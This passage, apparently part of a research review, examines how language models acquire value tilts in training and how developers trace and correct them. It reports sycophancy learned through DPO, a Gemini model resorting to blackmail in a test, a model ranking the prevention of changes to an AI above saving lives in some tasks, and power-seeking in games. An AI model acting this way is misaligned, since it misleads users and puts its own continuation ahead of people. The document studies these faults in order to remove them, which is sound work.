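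Liu and colleagues found a more systematic effect. They had pairs of models with opposite leanings answer questions about maths, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller models differed in the same direction as their teachers. They had deliberately given the teachers strong leanings, so ordinary chatbots may pass on less. Still, a developer who has another model write the SFT answers should check that model for tilts, even if none of the questions are political.

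### Choosing where to correct

Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining already establishes the match between a model's stances and its data, whereas Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT sets a model's values. Part of this disagreement comes from how they scored answers. Ceron and colleagues scored whether a model agreed or disagreed with a statement, while Bhatia and colleagues counted a refusal as neutral. A base model could lean left, learn from SFT to decline political questions, and so look neutral on Bhatia and colleagues' test without losing the lean. *The Neutral Mask* argues that something like this happened in Llama 3.1, where alignment training left the model's internal partisan structure intact. This is another reason to check a correction with forced-choice questions as well as open ones.

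SFT still looks like the best place to start. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares two Gemini models that received only SFT after pretraining with the finished models. The two groups behaved very similarly on tests of refusals, cheating and moral dilemmas. The team doesn't extend this result to other model families, and the tests didn't cover political stances.

Correcting a tilt early may also help the correction last. Liu and colleagues took Llama models that had come to favour Democratic answers and fine-tuned them towards Republican ones. This flipped an average of 26% to 28% of the Democratic answers in models that had favoured Democrats since their first stage of training. In models that had favoured Republicans at first and been reversed by later training, it flipped 37% for two-stage paths and 83% for three-stage paths.

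Deleting the suspect SFT examples may not be enough, however. In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, researchers trained a Gemini base model on 10,000 requests with answers from a more capable Gemini model. The trained model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Deleting the 734 requests where an answer mentioned a date had almost no effect on the confusion about the year, but keeping those requests and substituting answers from OLMo's training data largely removed it. Likewise, deleting 540 role-play requests had almost no effect on the blackmail, but substituting their answers largely removed it. Neither behaviour is a political slant, but the result suggests that the charity's developer should keep the requests that compare city and countryside projects and rewrite the answers.

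## Can a tilt be traced to the data or reward that caused it?

A developer has to find the examples or reward that caused a tilt before changing them. OpenAI traced an odd verbal habit in ChatGPT to a single reward. Researchers have had much less success with value tilts, partly because many tilts don't seem to come from any small set of examples.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. This is a verbal habit, not a value tilt, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains step by step how the company found the cause, an account companies rarely publish.

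The first clue came in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

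Goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI checked which conversations they came from. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The mentions would have been spread more evenly if the model had just picked up an internet fashion.

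The playful system prompt could explain part of this, but it couldn't easily explain why goblins became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore examined its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model writes answers and reward signals score them. It compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

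However, that reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, and goblins were also turning up without it. When OpenAI tracked both kinds of conversation over the course of training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. The habit had spread beyond the condition that OpenAI rewarded. Reusing the model's outputs then made it worse. Some rewarded answers contained goblins, so the model wrote more of them, and some of its answers became SFT examples for later training. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

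This evidence is convincing, but OpenAI doesn't report the most direct test, which would be retraining the same model without the suspect reward.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* reports that the instruction told the model never to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI also published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the goblins back, so the instruction evidently suppresses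 the habit without removing it.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), newer models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on 6 August. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published goblin counts for them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the changes to training worked.

A text search can count mentions of goblins in millions of answers with very little computing, and it gives the same result every time. A political lean has no such marker, so a judge has to read each answer, and different judges can give quite different results. OpenAI could also search its training data for the same words that appeared in the model's answers, but with a value tilt, the training data may contain nothing that resembles the behaviour.

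### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

OLMo 3 is a good model for tracing tilts, because its developers have released its training data and copies of the model from each stage of training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) asked the version with 7 billion weights 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to claims that an expert disagreed. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandoned for wrong ones. Sycophantic agreement is much closer to a value tilt than goblins are, since it affects what the user believes.

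The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, then stayed about the same through the final reinforcement learning stage. So the cause was almost certainly in the DPO stage, which used about 260,000 preference pairs.

But the pairs contain no obvious examples of the behaviour. Only 4% are multi-turn conversations, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 of those. In those 11, both answers do what the user asks and the preferred one is better. The researchers also had a language model judge how strongly every answer in the dataset endorsed the user's view. About 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones showed agreement. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time. If anything, a person reading this data would expect it to make a model less sycophantic.

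The researchers found the explanation in how OLMo's developers had produced the pairs. For about half of them, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. This is an easy way to get pairs in which one answer is usually better. But the large model is also 22.5 times as likely as the tiny one to give in when a user challenges it.

The DPO formula shows why this could matter. Call the model that writes the preferred answers $C$ and the one that writes the rejected answers $R$. To predict which of two answers is the preferred one, the model in training has to work out which of them $C$ wrote. The best evidence is how much more likely $C$ is than $R$ to write a given answer $y$. DPO makes its prediction from how far the model's own probabilities have moved since the start of the stage, so a model that learned to predict perfectly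 would satisfy

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)} = \ln \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)} + \text{constant}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two teachers give to the answer. The constant is the same for every answer to a given request. DPO therefore makes the student more like $C$ in whatever ways $C$ differs from $R$, including ways that nobody wanted.

Blank and colleagues approximated the right-hand side for sycophancy by $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the teachers' sycophancy rates. This goes beyond what the formula supports, because the formula applies to the kinds of answers in the training data, which don't include a model giving in to a user. To test the approximation, they trained 15 new students using different pairs of teachers from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. The log-ratio accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the students'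 sycophancy ($R^2$ = 0.76).

Training on these pairs with the original labels raised the sycophancy rate from 12% to 35%. Training with the labels swapped, so that the tiny model's answers became the preferred ones, lowered it from 12% to 0.6%. The requests and answers were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from which teacher the student learned to imitate and which it learned to avoid.

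Neither result proves that the teachers' sycophancy is the specific cause. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so teachers that differ greatly in sycophancy usually differ greatly in size and ability too, and swapping the labels reverses all of these differences at once. Swapping also trains the student to prefer a much weaker model's answers, so it is useful as a test but not as a correction. Still, a developer can tell that this pair of teachers is a problem without knowing which difference is responsible.

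Other experiments support the idea that the contrast between teachers is responsible. SFT on the preferred answers alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other methods that contrast good and bad examples raised it at least as much as DPO. A different model, Tülu 3, became slightly less sycophantic during its original DPO stage, which used answers from many models. When the researchers rewrote its pairs with the same two Qwen teachers, its sycophancy more than doubled.

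### How data attribution works

Blank and colleagues traced the tilt to a pair of teachers. Data attribution is more ambitious and tries to trace a behaviour to individual examples. Attribution methods give each example a score that estimates how the model would change if it were retrained without that example, because actually retraining the model 260,000 times would take too much compute.

Gradient methods build on the inner product between two gradients, which predicts how a small training step on one example changes some behaviour. An influence function adds a correction for the rest of the training data. Suppose training has settled at weights $\theta^*$, where the gradient of the total error is zero. If the developer gives example $m$ slightly more weight, the model's weights shift until the gradient is zero again. How far they shift depends on the curvature of the error, which the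 matrix $H$ records. The effect on a behaviour $\phi$, per unit of extra weight $w_m$, is

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_m$$

where $\nabla\ell_m$ is the gradient of the model's error on that example. If $\phi$ measures the charity's city tilt, a large positive score marks an example that makes the tilt worse.

For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ would have about 49 quintillion entries, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC. Real training also rarely settles completely. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues found standard influence functions ineffective at identifying harmful training records, and developed a version that scores individual words and word fragments. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* likewise describes gradient-based attribution as noisy and computationally demanding.

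Probe methods work with the model's internal activations and are much cheaper. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes one for DPO. Goodfire, an interpretability company, began with questions that the model answered differently before and after DPO. It ran both answers through the earlier model, averaged the activations for each, and subtracted one average from the other. The mean of these differences over many questions is a direction, $v_b$, that represents the change in behaviour. For each training pair, Goodfire then subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one to get $v_d$. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

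$$\text{score} = \frac{v_b \cdot v_d}{|v_b|\,|v_d|}$$

A score near 1 means the pair pushes the model in the same direction as the change in behaviour, and a score near −1 means it pushes the opposite way.

*Concept Influence* (2026) describes an influence method that measures the effects of training data on a direction in the model's activations instead of on single test answers. It shows mathematically that simple probe methods are first-order approximations of this method. The probes performed competitively at filtering a real dataset for safety and ran about 20 times faster.

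### Filtering examples and retraining

An attribution score is only a prediction. To test it, researchers remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour weakens more than when they remove examples at random.

Goodfire's method passed this test on a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2. After DPO, the model complied with many harmful requests it had previously refused, but only if the request came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. The highest-scoring pairs were mostly requests for crude or offensive writing in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. When Goodfire removed the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and repeated the DPO stage, the harmful behaviour fell by 63%, and scores on tests of maths, instruction following and excessive refusal didn't get worse. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead cut the behaviour by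 78% but slightly reduced the maths score.

Scoring all the data with the finished probe cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model judge. Both alternatives reduced the behaviour less than the probe did, except when Goodfire removed only a few pairs.

Blank and colleagues tried the same approach on OLMo 3's sycophancy, but it barely changed even when they removed as many as 60,000 pairs, almost a quarter of the data. The one difference in their procedure was that they ran each answer through the model that wrote it, whereas Goodfire ran both answers through the earlier model. Using two models could have mixed other differences between them into the direction and made the scores worse.

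But a better probe probably wouldn't have helped much. Training on about 75,000 random pairs written by the two Qwen teachers was enough to produce the full level of sycophancy, so a developer could throw away more than 70% of the original dataset and still get the same tilt. Another method, which selects pairs that would make a model behave as if it had a sycophantic system prompt, did no better. Under OLMo's own training settings, the 25,000 pairs it selected produced no more sycophancy than 25,000 random ones.

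In an experiment with bad career advice, Paulo and colleagues were able to find influential examples using gradient scores. The effect was larger when they trained on small selections of the data than when they removed a fifth of it. Training on one selection of 5% of the bad advice produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size produced only 20%. They also sorted the data into ten equal groups by score and trained a model on each. Misalignment was about 20 percentage points higher with the highest-scoring group than with a random tenth of the data, and about 20 points lower with the lowest-scoring group.

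Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain why some examples had more influence than others. They had a language model rate the examples on qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and potential for harm. Examples with high influence scores were somewhat more likely to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but choosing data by these ratings had a smaller effect than choosing it by influence score. A developer could therefore delete the influential examples but wouldn't know what to avoid when collecting the next dataset.

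### Filtering for actual value tilts

All the advice in that experiment was bad by design. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested filtering on leanings that nobody had introduced on purpose. They gave OLMo 3 a shortened round of SFT with about 25,000 examples and measured seven behaviours, including a liberal lean, a lean towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and a habit of telling users that their feelings are valid. Then they scored every example with probes, other activation methods, EK-FAC and a language model judge, removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, and trained again.

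For most of the behaviours, including both political leans, filtering worked about as well as removing examples at random. The only clear exception was refusal of harmful requests, which filtering weakened. Filtering out 10% of the data didn't reduce the feelings habit at all, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word like "feeling" or "concern".

Rosser and Lee also tested the scoring methods, which could be at fault, on a mixture of 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, removing half of the data each time.

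| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Risky examples among them | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| (Nothing removed) | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Several of the methods can find bad examples when those examples are the cause, but the political leans must come from something else. Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo 3 already had most of these behaviours before SFT, as part of a general assistant character, and that almost any SFT data brings that character out. OLMo 3's earlier training had already included reasoning and instruction-following text much like the SFT data. They also found that training only on coding problems produced the same liberal lean, which supports their explanation.

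This complicates the case for correcting tilts during SFT. Bhatia and colleagues found that the choice of SFT dataset could change a model's stances considerably, but they compared whole datasets. Replacing a whole dataset may work even when deleting parts of it doesn't. Rosser and Lee's experiment was also small. They trained only an added set of weights on about 1% of the usual data, and barely half of the resulting model's answers were usable as an assistant's replies. These limits would make small improvements hard to detect, though they don't explain why random removal did just as well.

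Filtering has had some success with gender bias. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (2025) reports a method that beat earlier ones by up to 44.1% at detecting the training data responsible for it. The experiments also covered data that weakens a model's refusals, and retraining on the filtered data made models safer. So at least some value tilts can be traced, though much depends on how the cause is distributed through the data.

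### When tracing works

Attributing a tilt to training examples works best when a small share of them causes most of it. Suppose 100,000 examples together push a model 100 units towards favouring city projects. If 5,000 of them cause the whole push, a good method can find those examples, and removing them eliminates it. If each example adds a thousandth of a unit, even a perfect method that removes 10,000 examples leaves 90 units. Google DeepMind makes the same point about its Gemini experiments. Attribution normally estimates the effect of removing a little data, so it suits behaviours that depend on a few examples and fails when any large enough part of the data would produce the behaviour on its own.

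When the cause is spread across many training examples, it makes more sense to investigate whole sources. In Goodfire's experiment, 20 models had written the answers, and leaving out those from the four worst models cut the harmful behaviour by 84%, more than removing the highest-scoring pairs did. Google DeepMind found that its students' tendencies broadly followed those of the models that wrote their training answers. Blackmail increased when Gemini answered just 89 of 10,000 requests, all of which one of the models had refused. If one of the models that write the charity's training answers strongly favours cities, the developer can replace that model without knowing which of its answers cause the tilt. For preference pairs, Blank and colleagues recommend choosing preferred and rejected answers from models with similar levels of sycophancy, for example by drawing on a large pool of models.

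A distinctive signal also helps. In Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company planted goblins in a preference dataset, which made a model bring them up in about half of its responses. Its tools found the planted data and removed the effect. They also predicted which behaviours DPO would strengthen or weaken before any training took place, with an $R^2$ of 0.9. That would have been valuable to OpenAI, which found its goblins too late for GPT-5.5. (Goodfire is building these tools into a product, so it has an interest in good results.)

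The same tools did less well with sycophancy. Goodfire found that DPO on the preference data behind OLMo 3 taught models to praise users who asked nonsensical but profound-sounding questions about physics, and it could only partly reduce this behaviour. Its general tests had shown roughly no change in sycophancy, although Blank and colleagues found a large increase with the same data. The two teams probably tested different things, since praising a user and giving in to one are separate behaviours. A developer who relied on Goodfire's general tests would have had no reason to look for a cause.

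Finally, tracing requires access to the whole pipeline. OpenAI needed its usage data, its reward scores and answers from the middle of training, which outsiders could not have examined. Even open models can be incompletely documented. Blank and colleagues couldn't calculate the teachers' average sycophancy for Tülu 3's original data because its developers hadn't specified which model wrote which answer. Outsiders also can't rely on a different model as a substitute. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores from one model were less effective for filtering another's training data, and on career and educational advice some models' scores were even negatively correlated. Tracing is easiest when the cause is a written instruction, such as the single guideline behind a slant in xAI's chatbot Grok, but it still requires access to that instruction.

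## Can retraining remove a tilt and leave the model's abilities intact?

A developer who can't trace a tilt to its source can still train the finished model towards the intended values. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) describes an early attempt, which fine-tuned GPT-3 on just 80 written questions and answers about sensitive topics such as violence, health and politics. Human raters judged that the retrained models followed the intended values more closely than the originals, and the effect grew with model size. OpenAI also reported no loss of performance on other tasks. However, these were base models, so there was little established behaviour to override. Later experiments have tried to change the values of models that already work as assistants.

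### Fitting a utility to each outcome

To change a model's preferences, a developer first needs to measure them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did both in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair 20 times, ten in each order, so that any bias toward the first option would cancel out.

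They then gave every outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$, chosen so that this formula matched the model's choices as closely as possible:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The left side is the probability that the model picks $x$ over $y$, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Take some invented numbers: suppose the fall in poverty has an average utility of 1.2 and a spread of 0.6, while the kayak has an average of 0.2 and a spread of 0.8. The averages differ by 1, and $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.8^2}$ is also 1. Since $\Phi(1)$ is about 0.84, the model should choose the fall in poverty about 84% of the time.

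One pair can't determine four numbers, so the researchers fitted the utilities to about 9,000 pairs and checked them on pairs they had left out. GPT-4o's utilities predicted 92.0% of its choices on those pairs, compared with 50.3% for a model that answers at random. More capable models generally had more coherent preferences.

Some of those preferences were tilts. Most models' preferences clustered closely on 150 US policy proposals, which the researchers connect with earlier reports of a left lean. GPT-4o also appeared to value one Japanese life about as much as 10 American lives, and one atheist's life about as much as 10 Christian lives.

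These exchange rates need another step. For each group $X$, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving $N$ lives:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

They then looked for the numbers of lives in different groups that have equal utility. If two groups have the same $a$, the exchange rate between them is $e^{(b_1 - b_2)/a}$. If $b_1$ exceeds $b_2$ by 2.3$a$, the rate is 10 to 1, but half that gap gives only about 3 to 1. A modest error in the utilities can therefore change the exchange rate a lot, even if the ranking of the groups is correct.

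### Do these choices reveal stable values?

Mazeika and colleagues asked the model which "state of the world" it would prefer. They didn't say that its answer would decide who lived, or that the people in the other option would die. A model could reasonably take this as a question about which piece of news is more welcome, so a rate of 10 to 1 doesn't predict how GPT-4o would distribute medicine.

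The rates also depend on the task. Trhlik and colleagues measured utilities for 50 outcomes, using the same five models and kinds of task as in their study of countries. The overall ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least two tasks, and for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. Human life was one of the less stable categories. Seven of the outcomes were preventing one death in a particular world region. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing changes to an AI outranked six of these when the task was a school essay, two when it was a video script, and none in the other tasks.

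Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the utility measurement on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices on pairs left out of the fit. They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and the prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges who couldn't see the promise favoured the entry written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the model to do well produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so the models were capable of better work.

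This is good evidence against treating the utilities as drives, but a tilt can do harm without being a drive. The charity's model would do harm just by recommending city projects too often. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice on donations.

Models also show preferences when they have to act on their choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between tasks and then did the one they chose. More capable models again had more coherent preferences. All 20 avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, with a pooled effect equivalent to odds of about 6 to 1 against choosing them. A developer who looked only at the models' answers would miss this form of sycophancy. Forced choices therefore reveal real dispositions, but a correction based on them needs testing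 on the tasks the model will actually do.

### Retraining towards a simulated citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues wanted to replace a model's preferences with ones that had a better claim to represent the public. They used a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly, a group of people selected to mirror the population. For each question, Llama-3.3-70B played six citizens whose age, job, income and other details came from US census records. The researchers randomly assigned each citizen to one of the two main parties. If four of the six preferred outcome 1, the target probability $p$ for that outcome was 4/6.

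They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 10,196 of these questions by minimising

$$-p \log P_\theta(o_1) - (1-p)\log P_\theta(o_2)$$

where $P_\theta(o_1)$ and $P_\theta(o_2)$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two options. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the assembly's votes, so training aims for a 50/50 split where the assembly is evenly divided.

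On 2,550 questions left out of training, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, which removed about two thirds of the disagreements. This is a strong result, but the test questions were fairly similar to the training questions. The questions compared pairs drawn from only 373 outcomes, and each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the model mostly had to make new comparisons between familiar outcomes.

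The political result is harder to judge. Mazeika and colleagues describe the bias as "visibly reduced" because the retrained model moved away from the cluster of other models on a plot of policy preferences, but they don't give a number. They also instructed the simulated citizens differently by party, telling Democrats not to assume far-left views and Republicans not to assume moderate ones. This may have offset a left lean in the model playing the citizens, or it may have shifted the target to the right. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept, and a real assembly would be a better source of targets.

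The checks on ability were limited too. Mazeika and colleagues say that an extra term in the training loss "preserves performance", but they report no ability benchmark from before and after retraining. They did test how often the model's answers to open-ended questions matched its own highest-utility option, and that share fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. They consider this mostly preserved, but it is a fall of almost a fifth, which suggests that the model's free answers followed its new preferences less closely than they had followed the old ones. Zhou and Ackerman did not repeat the retraining, so the evidence for it comes from one fairly small model.

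### Penalising departures from the original model

The usual way to protect everything else during a correction is to penalise the model for departing from its original behaviour. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for giving answer $y$ to request $x$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}$$

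The first term is the average reward. The sum is the KL divergence between the model being trained and the original, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The charity's original model picks the city project 70% of the time. Moving it to 50% gives a divergence of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.09. Overshooting to 30% gives about 0.34, nearly four times as much, so the penalty makes training on the developer's reward less likely to reverse the tilt.

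The objective also has a known solution. The best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{ref}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If every answer to a request earns the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for all of them, so the model answers exactly as before. In theory, then, retraining with a reward that depends only on the tilt leaves the rest of the model's behavior unchanged.

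Real rewards are rarely that precise, and a reward that favours even-handed answers may also favour vague ones. Training also applies the penalty only to requests the developer includes, so answers to other requests can change without increasing the penalty.

This is why developers mix in ordinary data. Mazeika and colleagues ran general instructions through both the original model and the model in training, and used the extra term to penalise differences between their internal activations. A simpler version adds ordinary requests to the fine-tuning data, with the answers the original model would give. As with projection, both versions directly protect only what the developer's examples cover.

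### Unlearning stereotypes

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much these safeguards can contribute. Its experiment on social stereotypes used StereoSet, a collection of sentences about gender, profession, race and religion. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence than to its opposite, so 50 is neutral. A separate language score measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to a meaningful sentence than to a meaningless one.

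Their method, BiasUnlearn, lowers the probability of stereotypical sentences with this loss:

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)$$

BiasUnlearn makes stereotyped sentences less likely using essentially the DPO formula without the preferred answer. The push weakens as a sentence becomes less likely, which makes training more stable than simply maximising the model's error on stereotypes. BiasUnlearn also trains the model on the opposite sentences and applies a KL penalty on unrelated text, where the penalty doesn't counteract the correction. If the score for one kind of stereotype drops below 50 during training, the two sets of sentences swap roles.

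The researchers compared BiasUnlearn with four earlier methods on Llama3-8B.

| Method | Stereotype score (50 is neutral) | Change in language score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 67.7 | – |
| Training on the opposite sentences | 55.2 | +4.3 |
| Self-Debias (uses the model's own recognition of bias) | 57.5 | −35.8 |
| CAFIE (evens out word probabilities across groups) | 64.4 | −5.1 |
| BiasEdit (edits the weights) | 45.2 | −26.1 |
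| BiasUnlearn | 51.7 | −0.4 |

Two of the earlier methods badly damaged the model's language, so a correction can harm abilities. The 4.3 increase in score isn't a good sign either. The researchers argue that this kind of training can't add general ability, so a higher score means the model has overfitted to the data.

Removing BiasUnlearn's safeguards reduced the model's language ability. After 1,000 training steps, GPT2-large had a language score of 93.0 with the full method, 88.2 without the KL penalty, and 57.7 without the training on opposite sentences. Removing the KL penalty also reversed the bias, with the stereotype score falling to 43.1.

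DPO had a similar problem with overshooting. Every preference pair favoured the same side, so the model's stereotype score kept falling as training went on, and the developer would have to stop at the right moment.

The chat version of Llama3-8B is the best test of abilities. BiasUnlearn lowered the model's stereotype score from 66.0 to 48.4. The model's MT-bench conversation score fell from 7.83 to 7.68, and the largest drop across six tests of language understanding was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correction also extended to CrowS-Pairs, a different collection of stereotypes, where the base model's religion score fell from 74.3 to 52.4.

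This is the clearest evidence here that retraining can largely remove a measured tilt with little loss of ability. However, it covers only one kind of tilt, and a score of 50 is an average. A model could score 50 by favouring stereotypes about some groups and reversing them for others, much as Correction 2 evened out the charity's total by picking whichever project came first.

### Training on value surveys

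Many values have no dataset of matched sentences like those used for stereotypes, but a survey is easier to write. In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) had three models rate statements about 20 human values, such as achievement and personal security, from 1 to 6. They then fine-tuned each model to give low ratings to statements about one value while repeating its original ratings for the other 19. The unchanged ratings are there to protect the other values, as ordinary data protect general skills. They also trained a version on the original ratings alone, to separate the effect of changing a value from the effect of training on surveys.

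On statements left out of training, ratings of the target value fell by an average of 2.0 points in Llama3.1 8B, 2.2 in Qwen3 8B and 1.9 in Falcon3 7B. Ratings of the other values moved much less.

Behaviour was less consistent. The researchers gave the models moral dilemmas from Reddit and measured how far the probabilities of their verdicts moved in the expected direction. The average shift was 11.4 percentage points in Qwen, 2.9 in Llama and 0.9 in Falcon. Falcon's ratings for personal security fell by 2.2 points, but its verdicts on dilemmas about security moved 6.4 percentage points the wrong way, so a developer who checked only the survey would have wrongly concluded that the correction had worked.

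The models also played text adventure games that track harm and power-seeking. When Nie and colleagues trained Qwen on a profile of values meant to reduce power-seeking, its power-seeking fell by about a fifth and the harm it did to other characters by almost half. It played about as well as the comparison version, scoring 121.6 against 117.9, a difference well within the variation between runs. The other two models barely improved, perhaps because they had been much less harmful to begin with. The game score is a narrow measure of ability, and the study doesn't include a general benchmark.

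### Keeping knowledge and values in separate models

Another way to protect a model's knowledge is to leave its weights unchanged. *VISA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) freezes the original model and trains a second, smaller one to rewrite its answers. A detector scores the original answer on ten values, and another component converts an instruction such as "make this more traditional" into a target score for each. The rewriter is rewarded for how closely its answer matches the target scores and for whether it implies the same facts as the original.

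The trained rewriter scored 0.87 for factual consistency, compared with 0.84 for the best result from prompting a commercial model. Training improved its match with the target values only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.71. Gemini 3 Pro matched the values better, at about 0.75, but its consistency dropped to 0.49 with detailed instructions.

Freezing the original model preserves its knowledge, but also its tilt. The rewriter can only work with what the first model wrote. If the charity's model leaves out the strengths of a countryside project, a rewriter that must preserve the facts cannot restore them. It might even have to preserve the recommendation, which is part of the answer's content. Using a separate rewriter is therefore better suited to correcting tone and emphasis than to correcting biased decisions.

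### What an ability test can and can't show

If a model's scores on a good range of tests stay the same after a correction, the abilities those tests measure have probably survived. But a small loss could go unnoticed, because on a 1,000-question test with a score around 70%, chance alone can move the result by almost 3 points either way. The tests also cover only some of the model's skills.

Unchanged scores are much weaker evidence about the model's other values, because ability tests mostly use questions that have a right answer. When Bhatia and colleagues post-trained models, the models' stances changed considerably with no loss of ability. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three models on factual material in fields such as maths, medicine and law, and the models' values also drifted, even though nothing in the training was meant to change them.

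A developer has to measure other values directly, starting with the ones most closely related to the value being corrected. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the BiasUnlearn paper that their method doesn't fully separate different biases. Race and religion overlap in the real world, and a correction aimed at one can also change weights that affect the other.

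## Does training one value change a model's other values?

Training one value into a model usually changes others as well. Some changes are welcome, such as more frequent refusals of dangerous requests after training on honesty, while others are harmful, such as wrong medical answers after training on warmth. The best evidence comes from studies that train many copies of a model, each on a different value, and measure how the rest of its behaviour changes. Most of these studies add a value, so their results apply only partly to a developer who wants to remove one to correct a tilt.

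### Fifteen values, one at a time

Arora and colleagues started with four public collections of preference pairs. They used a language model to list the values expressed in every answer and chose 15 to study, from empathy and honesty to deception and violence. For each value, they kept only the pairs in which exactly one of the two answers expressed it. If that answer had been marked as worse, they swapped the labels so that DPO would always reward the value.

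They had to swap a lot of labels. In 35,352 of the 66,509 pairs for empathy, the empathetic answer was the one marked as worse. Training on those pairs teaches a model to prefer answers that the original judges had disliked, perhaps for reasons unrelated to empathy, and this could cause side effects of its own. The value labels were also imperfect. Human annotators saw the intended value in 77% of the sampled answers on average, but in only 38% of those for empathy. (Arora and colleagues think people expect empathy from any chatbot and so tend not to notice it.)

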